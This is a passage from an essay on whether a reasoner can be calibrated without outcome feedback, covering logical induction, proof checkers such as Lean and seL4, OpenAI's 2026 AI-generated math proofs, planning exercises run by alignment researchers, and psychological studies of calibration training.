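Proofs are internal checks, but a logical inductor uses them as a forecaster uses the next day's weather. They determine which traders gain, and the market has to adjust its prices to stop those gains from growing without limit. If the deductive process never published anything, the prices would only have to agree with one another. The prices of a statement and its negation would have to add up to $1, for instance, but the false one could stay at 90 cents forever. The reasoner would be coherent, like the one in Dawid's theorem, but not guaranteed to be calibrated.

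So logical induction still relies on feedback, but it shows that a reasoner can sometimes produce that feedback itself. The programmer in Zhu's operating system example could guess whether each of thousands of small routines was correct, then prove or disprove each guess and record how often the guesses were right, all without running a program. The Mars engineer can't use proofs to check guesses about the density of the planet's air.

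Even for the programmer, the theorems guarantee less than Zhu wanted. They describe what happens in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor can be badly wrong about the first trillion statements in a sequence and still satisfy every theorem. It becomes calibrated by losing money on its mistakes, whereas Zhu's reasoner has to be right about an important claim the first time.

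### Known chances

People can sometimes give good probabilities for events they have never seen. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) imagines a new casino game with an 8-sided die and a 20-sided die. Someone who has never watched the game can assign 1/8 to each face of the first die and 1/20 to each face of the second, and will probably be well calibrated. This assumes the dice are fair, which Höltgen regards as a simplified description that people have learned to rely on. They know from experience that they can't predict how a fair die will land, though a better observer might. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than uniform odds, and they used it successfully in casinos.

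Most conclusions don't come with a set of equally likely outcomes to count, but a reasoner can sometimes add randomness to the method. One common test for whether a large odd number is prime picks a random number and does a short calculation with it. Primes always pass, and mathematicians have proved that any odd number that isn't prime passes at most a quarter of the time. The chance that such a number passes 20 rounds, with a new random pick in each, is less than one in a trillion.

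Someone who uses this test can justifiably be highly confident about a number that nobody has examined before, without finding out whether any earlier result was right. The proof excludes every world in which the test often passes numbers it should reject, so the two-worlds argument doesn't apply. The user still has to trust the proof, the program and the source of random numbers. This approach works only for questions for which someone has found such a test.

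### Trusting a prior

A Bayesian starts with prior probabilities and updates them on the evidence, so it could respond to the two-worlds example by giving each world a probability. If it considers the worlds equally likely, it says 75%. That will be 15 points off on this kind of question, but the reasoner may face thousands of other kinds. If it is right about 90% of the time on half of them and about 60% on the rest, then 75% is calibrated across the collection. The priors have to match the real proportions, though, and the reasoner can't check this without outcomes.

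The prior matters much less once the forecaster has seen outcomes. Dawid gives the example of an event with an unknown but constant chance, where the forecaster at first considers every value of that chance equally likely. After the event has occurred r times in n trials, she gives it a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) on the next one. This probability is 50% before any trials, whatever the true chance is, and 89.9% after the event has occurred 900 times in 1,000 trials.

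Belot's main criticism of Bayesian forecasters is that they are certain of their own calibration. He found it odd that rationality should require people to be sure of success when they know that success is rare among the possibilities. He meant rare in the topological sense, so a Bayesian can reply that the failures are improbable. But Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster could say the same, and so could someone sure of the opposite pattern. The two can't both be right, so being certain of one's own calibration is no evidence for it.

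*On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration as a minimal sanity check. Forecasters should expect to pass it, so failing means something is wrong with their forecasts. The check is reasonable, but it requires outcomes. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects the comparison with long-run frequencies and proposes a definition on which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. Under that definition, calibration without outcomes would be easy, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to act on answers that might be right 90% or 60% of the time.

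Doubt about a premise also limits how confident the reasoner can be in what follows from it. Suppose a method is right 99.9% of the time if a premise holds and 60% of the time if it doesn't, and the reasoner is 95% sure of the premise. Its confidence in each answer should then be 0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 98%. Careful reasoning within the method can raise this figure only slightly. The errors are also correlated, because every answer depends on the same premise. If it is false, about 40% of the answers will be wrong, however many there are.

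### Resemblance to earlier questions

People most often justify their confidence by pointing to a record on similar questions. Höltgen uses a theorem about samples to explain why forecasts that have been calibrated in the past should stay calibrated. Suppose someone's predictions about a large set of events are too high by 20 points on average. The error would look smaller than 5 points in at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 predictions, and in at most 0.4% of the samples of 500. A good record on a few hundred predictions is therefore strong evidence of calibration on the whole set.

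The argument requires an unbiased sample, and Höltgen says he isn't trying to solve the general problem of why the future should resemble the past. A new question may not belong to the set. If the reasoner has a record of 500 bridges and now has to judge a spacecraft, the theorem applies only if both come from some larger class and the bridges are a fair sample of it. Bridges that someone happened to build and test are not a fair sample of a class that includes spacecraft.

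A reasoner could also rely on other people's records. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) studies someone who sees several experts' forecasts but never learns the outcomes. In one of its examples, adapted here to 90 days, Ann gives a one-in-three chance of rain for each of the first 60 days and a two-in-three chance for each of the last 30. Ben gives a two-in-three chance for each of the first 30 days and a one-in-three chance for each of the last 60.

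If both are calibrated, Ann's forecasts imply 20 rainy days in the first 60, and Ben's imply 20 in the first 30, so it doesn't rain at all from day 31 to day 60. Someone who compares the forecasts can be certain of this without seeing the weather, even though neither Ann nor Ben ever put the chance of rain below one in three.

The certainty depends entirely on the premise that Ann and Ben are calibrated. If it rains on half of those 30 days, they could still have made the same forecasts, and the person comparing the forecasts will never find out.

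## Proof as a substitute for trial

Zhu took his strongest evidence from mathematics, where people can trust a long and novel argument without any real-world event confirming it. He admitted that mathematicians make mistakes, but he thought that with a proof checker, a program that tests every line of an argument, they could become extremely confident of a proof, however long or unusual.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2018), in *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics*, explains why such a program is possible. By the early twentieth century, logicians had found that they could rewrite practically every rigorous proof as a series of steps that follow rules for manipulating symbols. A program can test whether each step follows the rules without understanding what the symbols mean. Here is a proof with three lines:

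| Line | Statement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If 8051 = 83 × 97, then 8051 is not prime | Already proved |
| 2 | 8051 = 83 × 97 | Already proved |
| 3 | 8051 is not prime | Lines 1 and 2, by the if-then rule |

The if-then rule lets anyone who has "if A, then B" and "A" write "B". The checker finds lines 1 and 2 in its library of proved statements. It then tests whether line 1 has the form "if A, then B", whether line 2 matches A symbol for symbol, and whether line 3 matches B. All three tests succeed, so it accepts the proof. If line 3 were "8051 is odd", the checker would reject it, even though it is true, because the rule doesn't produce it from lines 1 and 2.

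Checkers such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle apply this principle with richer rules. People, search programs or language models can write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. A user who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Checking a proof is an internal check because it needs no outcome from the world, but it still provides a lot of feedback. Someone who writes a proof in Lean submits a draft, learns which line fails, changes it and resubmits, perhaps hundreds of times. This is much like the engineer's work on exploding rockets, except that little is lost when a draft fails, and Zhu's definition allows any number of failed drafts.

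### Looking hard and finding no error

Zhu preferred proof to extreme caution because people have blind spots. Even if a billion people studied a rocket's blueprint and found no problem, they could trust it only as much as they trusted that no flaw lay in their blind spots.

He illustrated this with a plan that has 20 parts and works only if every part does. The planner thinks each part is 99.9% likely to work, but three are only 80% likely to, because of unusual situations that nobody considered. If the parts fail independently, the plan has about a 50% chance of success (0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³), while the planner expects about 98% (0.999²⁰).

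Zhu added that with 100 parts the chance would be close to zero. Whether it would depends on how many of the 100 have hidden flaws:

| Parts in the plan | Parts really at 80% | Chance the planner expects | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 15 | 90% | 3% |
| 100 | 3 | 90% | 46% |

Zhu is right if the share of flawed parts stays the same as the plan gets longer, as it probably would if each part brings its own unusual situations. If the longer plan still has only three flawed parts, it is almost as likely to work as the short one. But if the flaws come from one mistaken belief that affects several parts, those parts will tend to fail together, and multiplying their chances gives the wrong answer.

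Testing each part separately would help the planner a lot. A part that works 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. However, tests reveal a failure only if they include the situation that causes it. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it sometimes divided incorrectly, because engineers had left five entries out of a lookup table. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions, so even a billion random tests would have had only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The company set aside $475 million for the problem and later turned to formal verification, in which a machine-checked proof shows that a program or design meets a stated specification, in this case for every possible division.

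Language models that review proofs also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing mathematics, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify found another error, which broke the proof. The three clean reviews were weak evidence that the proof was correct, perhaps because systems from the same company tend to miss the same errors.

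### Hume's doubt about proofs

Human experts have also accepted false proofs for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. Around 1990 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but Voevodsky didn't find his error until 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of proof checkers. Zhu mentioned that the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, once accepted both a proof of a result and a proof of its negation.

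In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of 12 referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Nobody knew how often such a panel is wrong when it is 99% certain. Hales led a project to write out the whole proof so that software could check it, and his team finished in 2014.

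In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but people sometimes make mistakes in applying them, so their confidence in a proof should depend on how often they have been wrong before. He noted that mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more confident still when others approve it. He also used merchants' accounts as an example. If a clerk makes one mistake in every 1,000 additions, a sum with 500 additions has only about a 61% chance of being right (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Since a long sum consists of single additions, Hume concluded that no single addition can be completely certain either.

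If Hume is right, even a mathematician's confidence rests partly on a track record. Mathematicians can build that record by looking for mistakes as they reread their work or compare it with someone else's, without relying on events in the world. But they would count only the mistakes they found, so they would tend to overestimate their reliability.

Hume went further and argued that people must also doubt their estimate of their own reliability, then doubt that second judgement, and so on, until no confidence remains. This step doesn't work, because further doubt need not lower the estimate. Someone who thinks it equally likely that she is right 85% or 95% of the time should still be 90% confident.

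A proof checker makes far fewer mistakes than any person, but it still makes some. In 2020 a team led by Matthieu Sozeau noted that developers had found about one critical bug a year in the proof checker Coq. A person who writes down a proof they understand is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a search program that tries millions of candidates until the checker accepts one is more likely to.

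Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this kind of doubt into a formula while discussing whether physicists could rule out that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The chance of a disaster is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in 1,000 such arguments is flawed, and that the chance of disaster is one in 100 when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the chance of disaster, which is 10,000 times the argument's own figure. If a machine check reduced the chance of a flaw to one in a million, the total chance of disaster would fall to about one in 90 million. Proof checking can therefore justify much more confidence than careful reading,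 if the flaw is of a kind a checker can detect.

### The theorem and what people wanted

A proof checker can't detect that someone has proved the wrong statement. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

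Complete specifications of large programs are very hard to write. Davis notes that they can be almost as long as the program and much harder to understand. Proof works best when the goal is far simpler than the method, as with a program that computes sines. For large programs such as operating systems, engineers more often prove that particular kinds of bug are absent. Zhu made a similar concession about his operating system. Proof could rule out memory leaks, buffer overflows (writing past the end of allotted memory) and deadlocks (where parts of a program wait for each other forever), but "no serious bugs" is a broader requirement.

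The closest real example is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 9,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 50 million in Windows. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. Testing and other methods had found 16 bugs, and work on the proof found another 144. The proof assumed that the processor works as documented. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read kernel memory, and the developers had to change the Intel version of seL4 to protect it.

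CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and several other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were outside the verified part, for example in the description of one processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. After CompCert's developers fixed these, further testing that used about six years of processor time found no other case where it translated a program incorrectly. The other compilers had bugs in the stages that CompCert's proof covers.

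The results for CompCert and seL4 support Zhu's claim about the parts that the proofs cover. But the developers learned about the remaining faults from tests and other people's discoveries, feedback that Zhu's reasoner would not have.

Even a single theorem can be hard to state correctly. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated into a formal language and reviewed. An audit with AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven other theorems, the published statement was false because the Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, had received 511 corrections for mistranslation by October 2026.

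### The AI-generated proofs of 2026

Writing a machine-checked proof used to take a great deal of work. Davis mentions a theorem about groups, a type of algebraic structure, whose machine-checked proof took 15 people six years. By 2026 AI systems could do much of this work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that in September an OpenAI model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that translating the solution into formal language and verifying it took another 17 hours.

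On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 math problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

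If OpenAI's account is accurate, most of these papers came from first attempts in Zhu's sense. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said nearly every paper resulted from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, during which the model could write and discard drafts. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

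About 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Sutherland worries most about the others. He expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The withdrawals and revisions affected about 2% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors could be much higher, since few people had read them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions survived after revision, so a reader who had trusted them would have been right, even though some steps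 in the proofs were wrong.

The number of attempts also matters, as it did for the planner that drafted a million plans. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose the model wrote a proof for each, 300 of them were correct, and a careful reviewer caught 95% of the wrong ones. Only 62% of the accepted proofs would be correct. If the checker instead passed one wrong proof in a million, nearly all the accepted proofs would be correct. The model may have produced no proof for most of the problems it couldn't solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those problems, which would help outsiders judge how much selection took place.

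A formal proof supports only the formal theorem and may reveal little about the written argument it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked the model to turn it into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so its validity did not show that the original argument was correct.

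They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper uses bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, people can trust the theorem but can't assume that every lemma in the paper is true.

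The mismatch matters more when it concerns the main claim. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, and described the result as part of another famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the solver also proves further properties, and Woit said OpenAI had not proved them. His criticism could hold even if the Lean proof is flawless, because it concerns whether the theorem matches the announcement.

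Another result from the same day shows what proof can add to a long search. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve puzzles like the host's guest list must grow exponentially with the number of guests. Researchers had failed for decades to find a method that avoids this, and based hundreds of papers on the assumption that none exists. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports OpenAI's claim that its system had disproved the hypothesis and that Lean had verified the result. If the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, experts were confident of something false because they had searched hard for such a method and found none. The result would not show that P equals NP, because a method could avoid exponential growth and still take longer than any fixed power of the number of guests.

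### Proofs about plans

Zhu hoped to extend formal verification from mathematics to plans such as building a rocket. Parts of such a plan are already formal, including the software and the Newtonian physics calculations. He listed four more things that a theory of reliable planning would have to explain.

- **Abstractions.** A reasoner has to turn what it observes into a formal model and know when to trust the model. A checker can confirm that a parachute's speed follows from a formula for air resistance, but not that the formula is accurate for thin air at high speed.
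- **Bounded rationality.** A reasoner with limited computing power needs calibrated estimates of whether a plan will work. Logical induction, which Zhu considered a good start, is far too slow to use.
- **Self-trust.** The reasoner has to judge how reliable its own hardware and reasoning are. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the reasoner can't settle the matter with a proof in the system it already uses.
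- **Logical counterfactuals.** To choose between actions, a reasoner has to work out what would happen if it took each one. Suppose a deterministic program can prove that it will choose a parachute. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the program can prove both "if I choose rockets, the craft lands" and "if I choose rockets, the craft crashes".

Davis looked at the problem of abstraction in detail in a paper he described as exploratory. He asked whether software like a proof checker could test arguments in elementary physics, especially those that connect theory with observation, and named the imagined system Pavel. One of his examples is a well-known puzzle in which two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 75 and 25 miles an hour while a bird flies back and forth between them at 150. The trains meet after an hour, so the bird flies 150 miles.

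A person can solve the puzzle of the bird and the two trains in a moment, but Davis needed two pages of definitions and axioms to state it formally. He spent hours getting them right, despite 30 years of practice. The hardest part to formalize was the phrase "flies back and forth". Under one of his axioms, once the bird has been at the first train, it must fly toward the second at 150 miles an hour until it gets there.

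As printed, this axiom applies only if the bird is at the first train at some time after the start. But the bird begins at that train, so the axiom doesn't cover its first flight. The bird could fly off sideways at the start and never meet a train without violating the axiom. Replacing one "<" with "≤" would fix this. A human reader supplies the missing case without noticing, but a checker would have to use the axiom as written.

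For a Mars landing, the most useful theorem would be conditional, such as "if the surface pressure is about 85 millibars, this parachute will slow the craft to a safe speed". An engineer in the 1950s could have based a valid proof on that figure, which was far too high. The proof would at least have shown that the landing depended on the pressure, because a proof checker would reject it without that premise. But the engineer also has to decide what the model contains, and if the model has no boulders, the checker will accept the proof without any premise about them.

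## How people do without trials or feedback

A proof checker can't show an engineer what a model leaves out. Some AI alignment researchers have built exercises to test how well people notice such gaps when they get only one attempt.

John Wentworth, one of these researchers, runs a workshop in which a metal ball rolls down a toy-car ramp and off the end. Participants have to say where on the floor to put a cup to catch the ball. They can measure anything, throw the ball, or roll it part of the way, but they get only one run from the top of the ramp to the floor. Wentworth discourages tests that cover more than about half of that run.

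*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* combines several real attempts into a story about two participants, Alison and Robert. Alison calculates the ball's speed at the end of the ramp from the height it loses. Her first answer ignores the energy that goes into spinning the ball, which slows a solid ball rolling on a flat surface by about 15%, but she corrects this before the run. She also saw the ramp bend when Wentworth poked it. She assumes the effect is small because it looks too hard to calculate, and the ball misses the cup completely.

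Robert films the ball rolling to the bottom of the ramp. He notices how much the ramp bends, but realises he doesn't need to understand the ramp, because only the ball's final speed matters. He works out the speed from how far the ball moves between video frames, and repeats the measurement to check its consistency. He also films the ball falling, to check that air resistance won't make the standard formula inaccurate. Just before the run, he moves the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success.

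Robert measured what Alison had assumed, but he came close to running a full trial. One commenter thought that rolling the ball down the whole ramp was almost cheating, and once asked Wentworth whether the exercise was possible without it. Wentworth didn't know, but thought it seemed much harder that way. The post illustrates a good method, but it doesn't show how well people usually do, because it doesn't include how many have tried the exercise, how many succeeded, or how confident they were.

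### Planning before the first move

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, uses a video game called *Baba Is You*. Each level's rules are words on the board that the player can push around. For example, walls block the player while the words "wall is stop" are in a row, but the player can walk through them after pushing one of the words away. People normally learn the game by moving things to see what happens.

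In Arnold's version, described in *Exercise*, players look at an unfamiliar level and write a complete plan before they move. They guess how each new object will behave, list what might surprise them, and estimate the probability that each step will go as expected and that the whole plan will work. If the plan fails, they think again and write another. After three serious attempts, they can play normally. Arnold had tried this on about six people, including himself, when he published the instructions.

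*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* describes three junior alignment researchers who each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When it turned out to be false, each found another doubtful assumption and gave it about 70%, and then did the same a third time. All nine predictions were wrong. The only sign of learning was that one player lowered his figure to 60% after a failure.

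The players were confident because every level has a solution, so if all plans but one are impossible, the remaining plan must work. That inference holds only if the player has thought of every possible plan. These players had ruled out the plans they could think of, and then gave most of the remaining probability to their next idea. They should have saved more of it for ideas they hadn't had.

Someone who gives three plans in a row a 70% chance of working, each time knowing that the previous plan failed, implies that all three will fail only about 3% of the time (0.3³). This happened to all three players. Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and got similar results, and some people in it were 90% sure of plans that failed.

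A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One player's first plan worked. Another's failed, but that player had given it a suitably low chance. A player Arnold calls Bob made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance. Bob had expected surprises, but the mistakes were of kinds Bob hadn't thought of. The experience left Bob doubting whether long-term planning works at all.

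Bob's 50% estimate may have been accurate. Arnold's account suggests that all three plans failed, but three plans with an even chance each would all fail one time in eight. Still, Bob could lower his overall estimate to allow for unknown mistakes and not know which step to change to improve the plan.

In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, another participant described a more specific weakness. On three levels of the game, this person had too quickly dismissed options that seemed to conflict with how the world works. At one point only one solution seemed possible. More thinking did not turn up another, but once the game showed that this one was wrong, the participant found the right one immediately.

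Arnold also practised on *Thinking Physics*, a textbook of multiple-choice questions about physical situations. He aimed for 95% accuracy and thought he could improve significantly in six to eight weeks. After two weeks, he missed one of his five final questions. Five questions are too few to tell whether he had reached his goal, since someone with 95% accuracy would miss at least one about 23% of the time. He had also learned not to rely on a feeling of progress. On his first problem of this kind, he had tried several approaches and built models, which felt productive, but he got the wrong answer.

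These exercises are informal, and the reported results come from only a few people. The person running the exercise often chose the puzzles, and the game's designers made them counterintuitive on purpose. Arnold points out that the puzzles are easier than real research in some ways, because a solution definitely exists and the player learns at once whether a plan works.

### Teaching people how often they are right

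Psychologists have studied confidence with far more questions. In a typical experiment, people choose which of two cities has more people and then state how confident they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to improve people's confidence judgements over 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, they gave each person a summary, often called calibration feedback, of how their confidence compared with the share of their answers that were right, but didn't reveal which answers were right. Almost all the improvement came after the first summary, and a second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

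In a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 questions to people from these experiments, some of whom had finished training a year earlier. They compared this group with untrained people and with eight experts, including themselves. The experts were researchers and assistants familiar with the literature on overconfidence.

| Group | People | Answers right | Average confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy when "100%" sure | Rise in confidence for each 10-point rise in accuracy |
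|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 85% | 3.7 points |
| Trained | 15 | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 96% | 3.0 points |
| Experts | 8 | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 97% | 6.0 points |

The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they seem to have overcorrected. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found this mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people can change their confidence by learning about other people's mistakes.

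The last column compares easy and hard questions. The researchers called a question easy if the two numbers behind it, such as the populations of two cities, differed by more than a certain ratio. Participants got about 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones, but their confidence changed much less. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and training hadn't helped with this.

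Each group was therefore likely to be calibrated at only one level of difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that level as a test on which untrained people got 78% of answers right, trained people 63% and experts 58%. The trained people may have looked better calibrated only because the new test happened to be about as hard as their last round of practice, on which they had scored about 67%.

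This makes calibration hard to carry over to a new subject. To adjust their confidence, people would have to know how hard the new questions are for them, which means knowing how often they will be right. The researchers suspected that people have no separate sense of difficulty. A question feels hard when they are unsure of the answer, and that feeling is already part of their stated confidence.

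Learning the answers may not be enough to make people well calibrated. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and compared the effects of showing them outcomes with those of showing them different kinds of summary. Calibration feedback, one of these summaries, made the forecasters better calibrated and less prone to give probabilities that were too high. Such a summary saves people from remembering and counting many outcomes.

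Kadane and Lichtenstein doubted in 1982 whether training of this kind was worth pursuing. They thought experiments on calibration could help psychologists understand confidence but were less useful to people who assess probabilities for practical purposes.

### Experts who learn the outcome

Weather forecasters do much better than most people in these experiments. The US weather service has published chances of rain since the 1960s, and its forecasters soon find out whether it rained. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined thousands of forecasts made in Chicago in the 1970s and found that the stated chances closely matched how often it rained. Kelly and Mandel (2024) note in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are also well calibrated and also get prompt feedback.

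Knowing a subject well doesn't automatically make someone good at giving probabilities. In the early 1980s, Murphy and Harald Daan worked with forecasters in the Dutch town of Zierikzee who gave probabilities for wind, visibility and rain. In the first year, these were generally too high. The researchers showed the forecasters their results, and the second year's forecasts were considerably better calibrated.

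In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discussed when people should trust an expert's intuition. They had started from opposite sides, as Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying experts who make good decisions quickly. They ran no new experiment, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with good feedback.

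Klein describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house because the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. The floor soon collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant hadn't known about the basement, but he had seen enough ordinary fires to notice that this one was different, so his experience helped him even in an unusual case.

People can feel certain of judgments that are unreliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman helped assess future officers by watching how groups of them handled an obstacle. He and his colleagues felt sure of their predictions. Reports from the officers' school showed that the predictions were hardly better than guesses, but even after this feedback the assessors felt just as sure about the next group.

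Politics is less regular than the weather, and experts who comment on it seldom learn how accurate they were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a long study that political experts were persistently overconfident. He later helped run a large forecasting project to test whether better conditions could change this. *Developing expert political judgment* lists several weaknesses of earlier training studies, such as using poorly motivated students and testing them only once.

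*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a project in which 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events over three years. Some received about an hour of training, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. Some also worked in online teams.

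Moore and colleagues found that the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points on average, though the gap was larger for the most confident forecasts. Training halved the overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1 point. As new information arrived, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. These results are the best evidence that people can be well calibrated on varied questions in a difficult field. But all the questions were about world events, and the researchers didn't test whether the forecasters were calibrated about anything else.

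### Learning to be less certain

Training could improve calibration by helping people judge which of their answers are reliable, or just by making them less confident about everything. Lowering confidence across the board improves calibration in people who are overconfident but worsens it in everyone else.

Kelly and Mandel could tell these apart in a study of 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course with quizzes and feedback. Before and after the course, they answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations and stated their confidence. They also gave a range for each of 20 other populations, and were meant to be 90% sure that each range contained the true figure.

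The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because the average combines two tasks with opposite errors. The analysts had been overconfident about their ranges, and the course reduced that overconfidence. They had been underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and became more so after the course. Results from either task alone would also have given a misleading picture of the course's effect.

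The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other, although both tasks were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered confidence. Its materials had many more warnings about overconfidence than underconfidence, and the course taught people to assume their answer was wrong and explain why. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general improvement in judgement would not easily explain the opposite results on the two tasks.

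*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reported a similar effect in people who had watched an AI system express doubt. In the study, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 100 pictures, then an AI model's prediction instead after each of the next 100. They then judged a final set with no help or feedback.

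The researchers took a model that was right about 94% of the time and showed its predictions to three groups of 100 people, each in a different form. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. The second saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy, most of them near 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted label, "blast" or "not blast".

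Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, or from a typical error of about 25 points to about 20. The other two groups' errors barely changed, even though they too had seen 100 correct answers at the start. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, from roughly 70%.

At first, nearly half of the participants' answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, which was far too extreme for people who were right about 70% of the time. The cautious model gave them an example of a more suitable level of certainty, but they didn't learn to tell which cells deserved more confidence. The researchers tested them in the same session on the same kind of picture, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts or carries over to other tasks.

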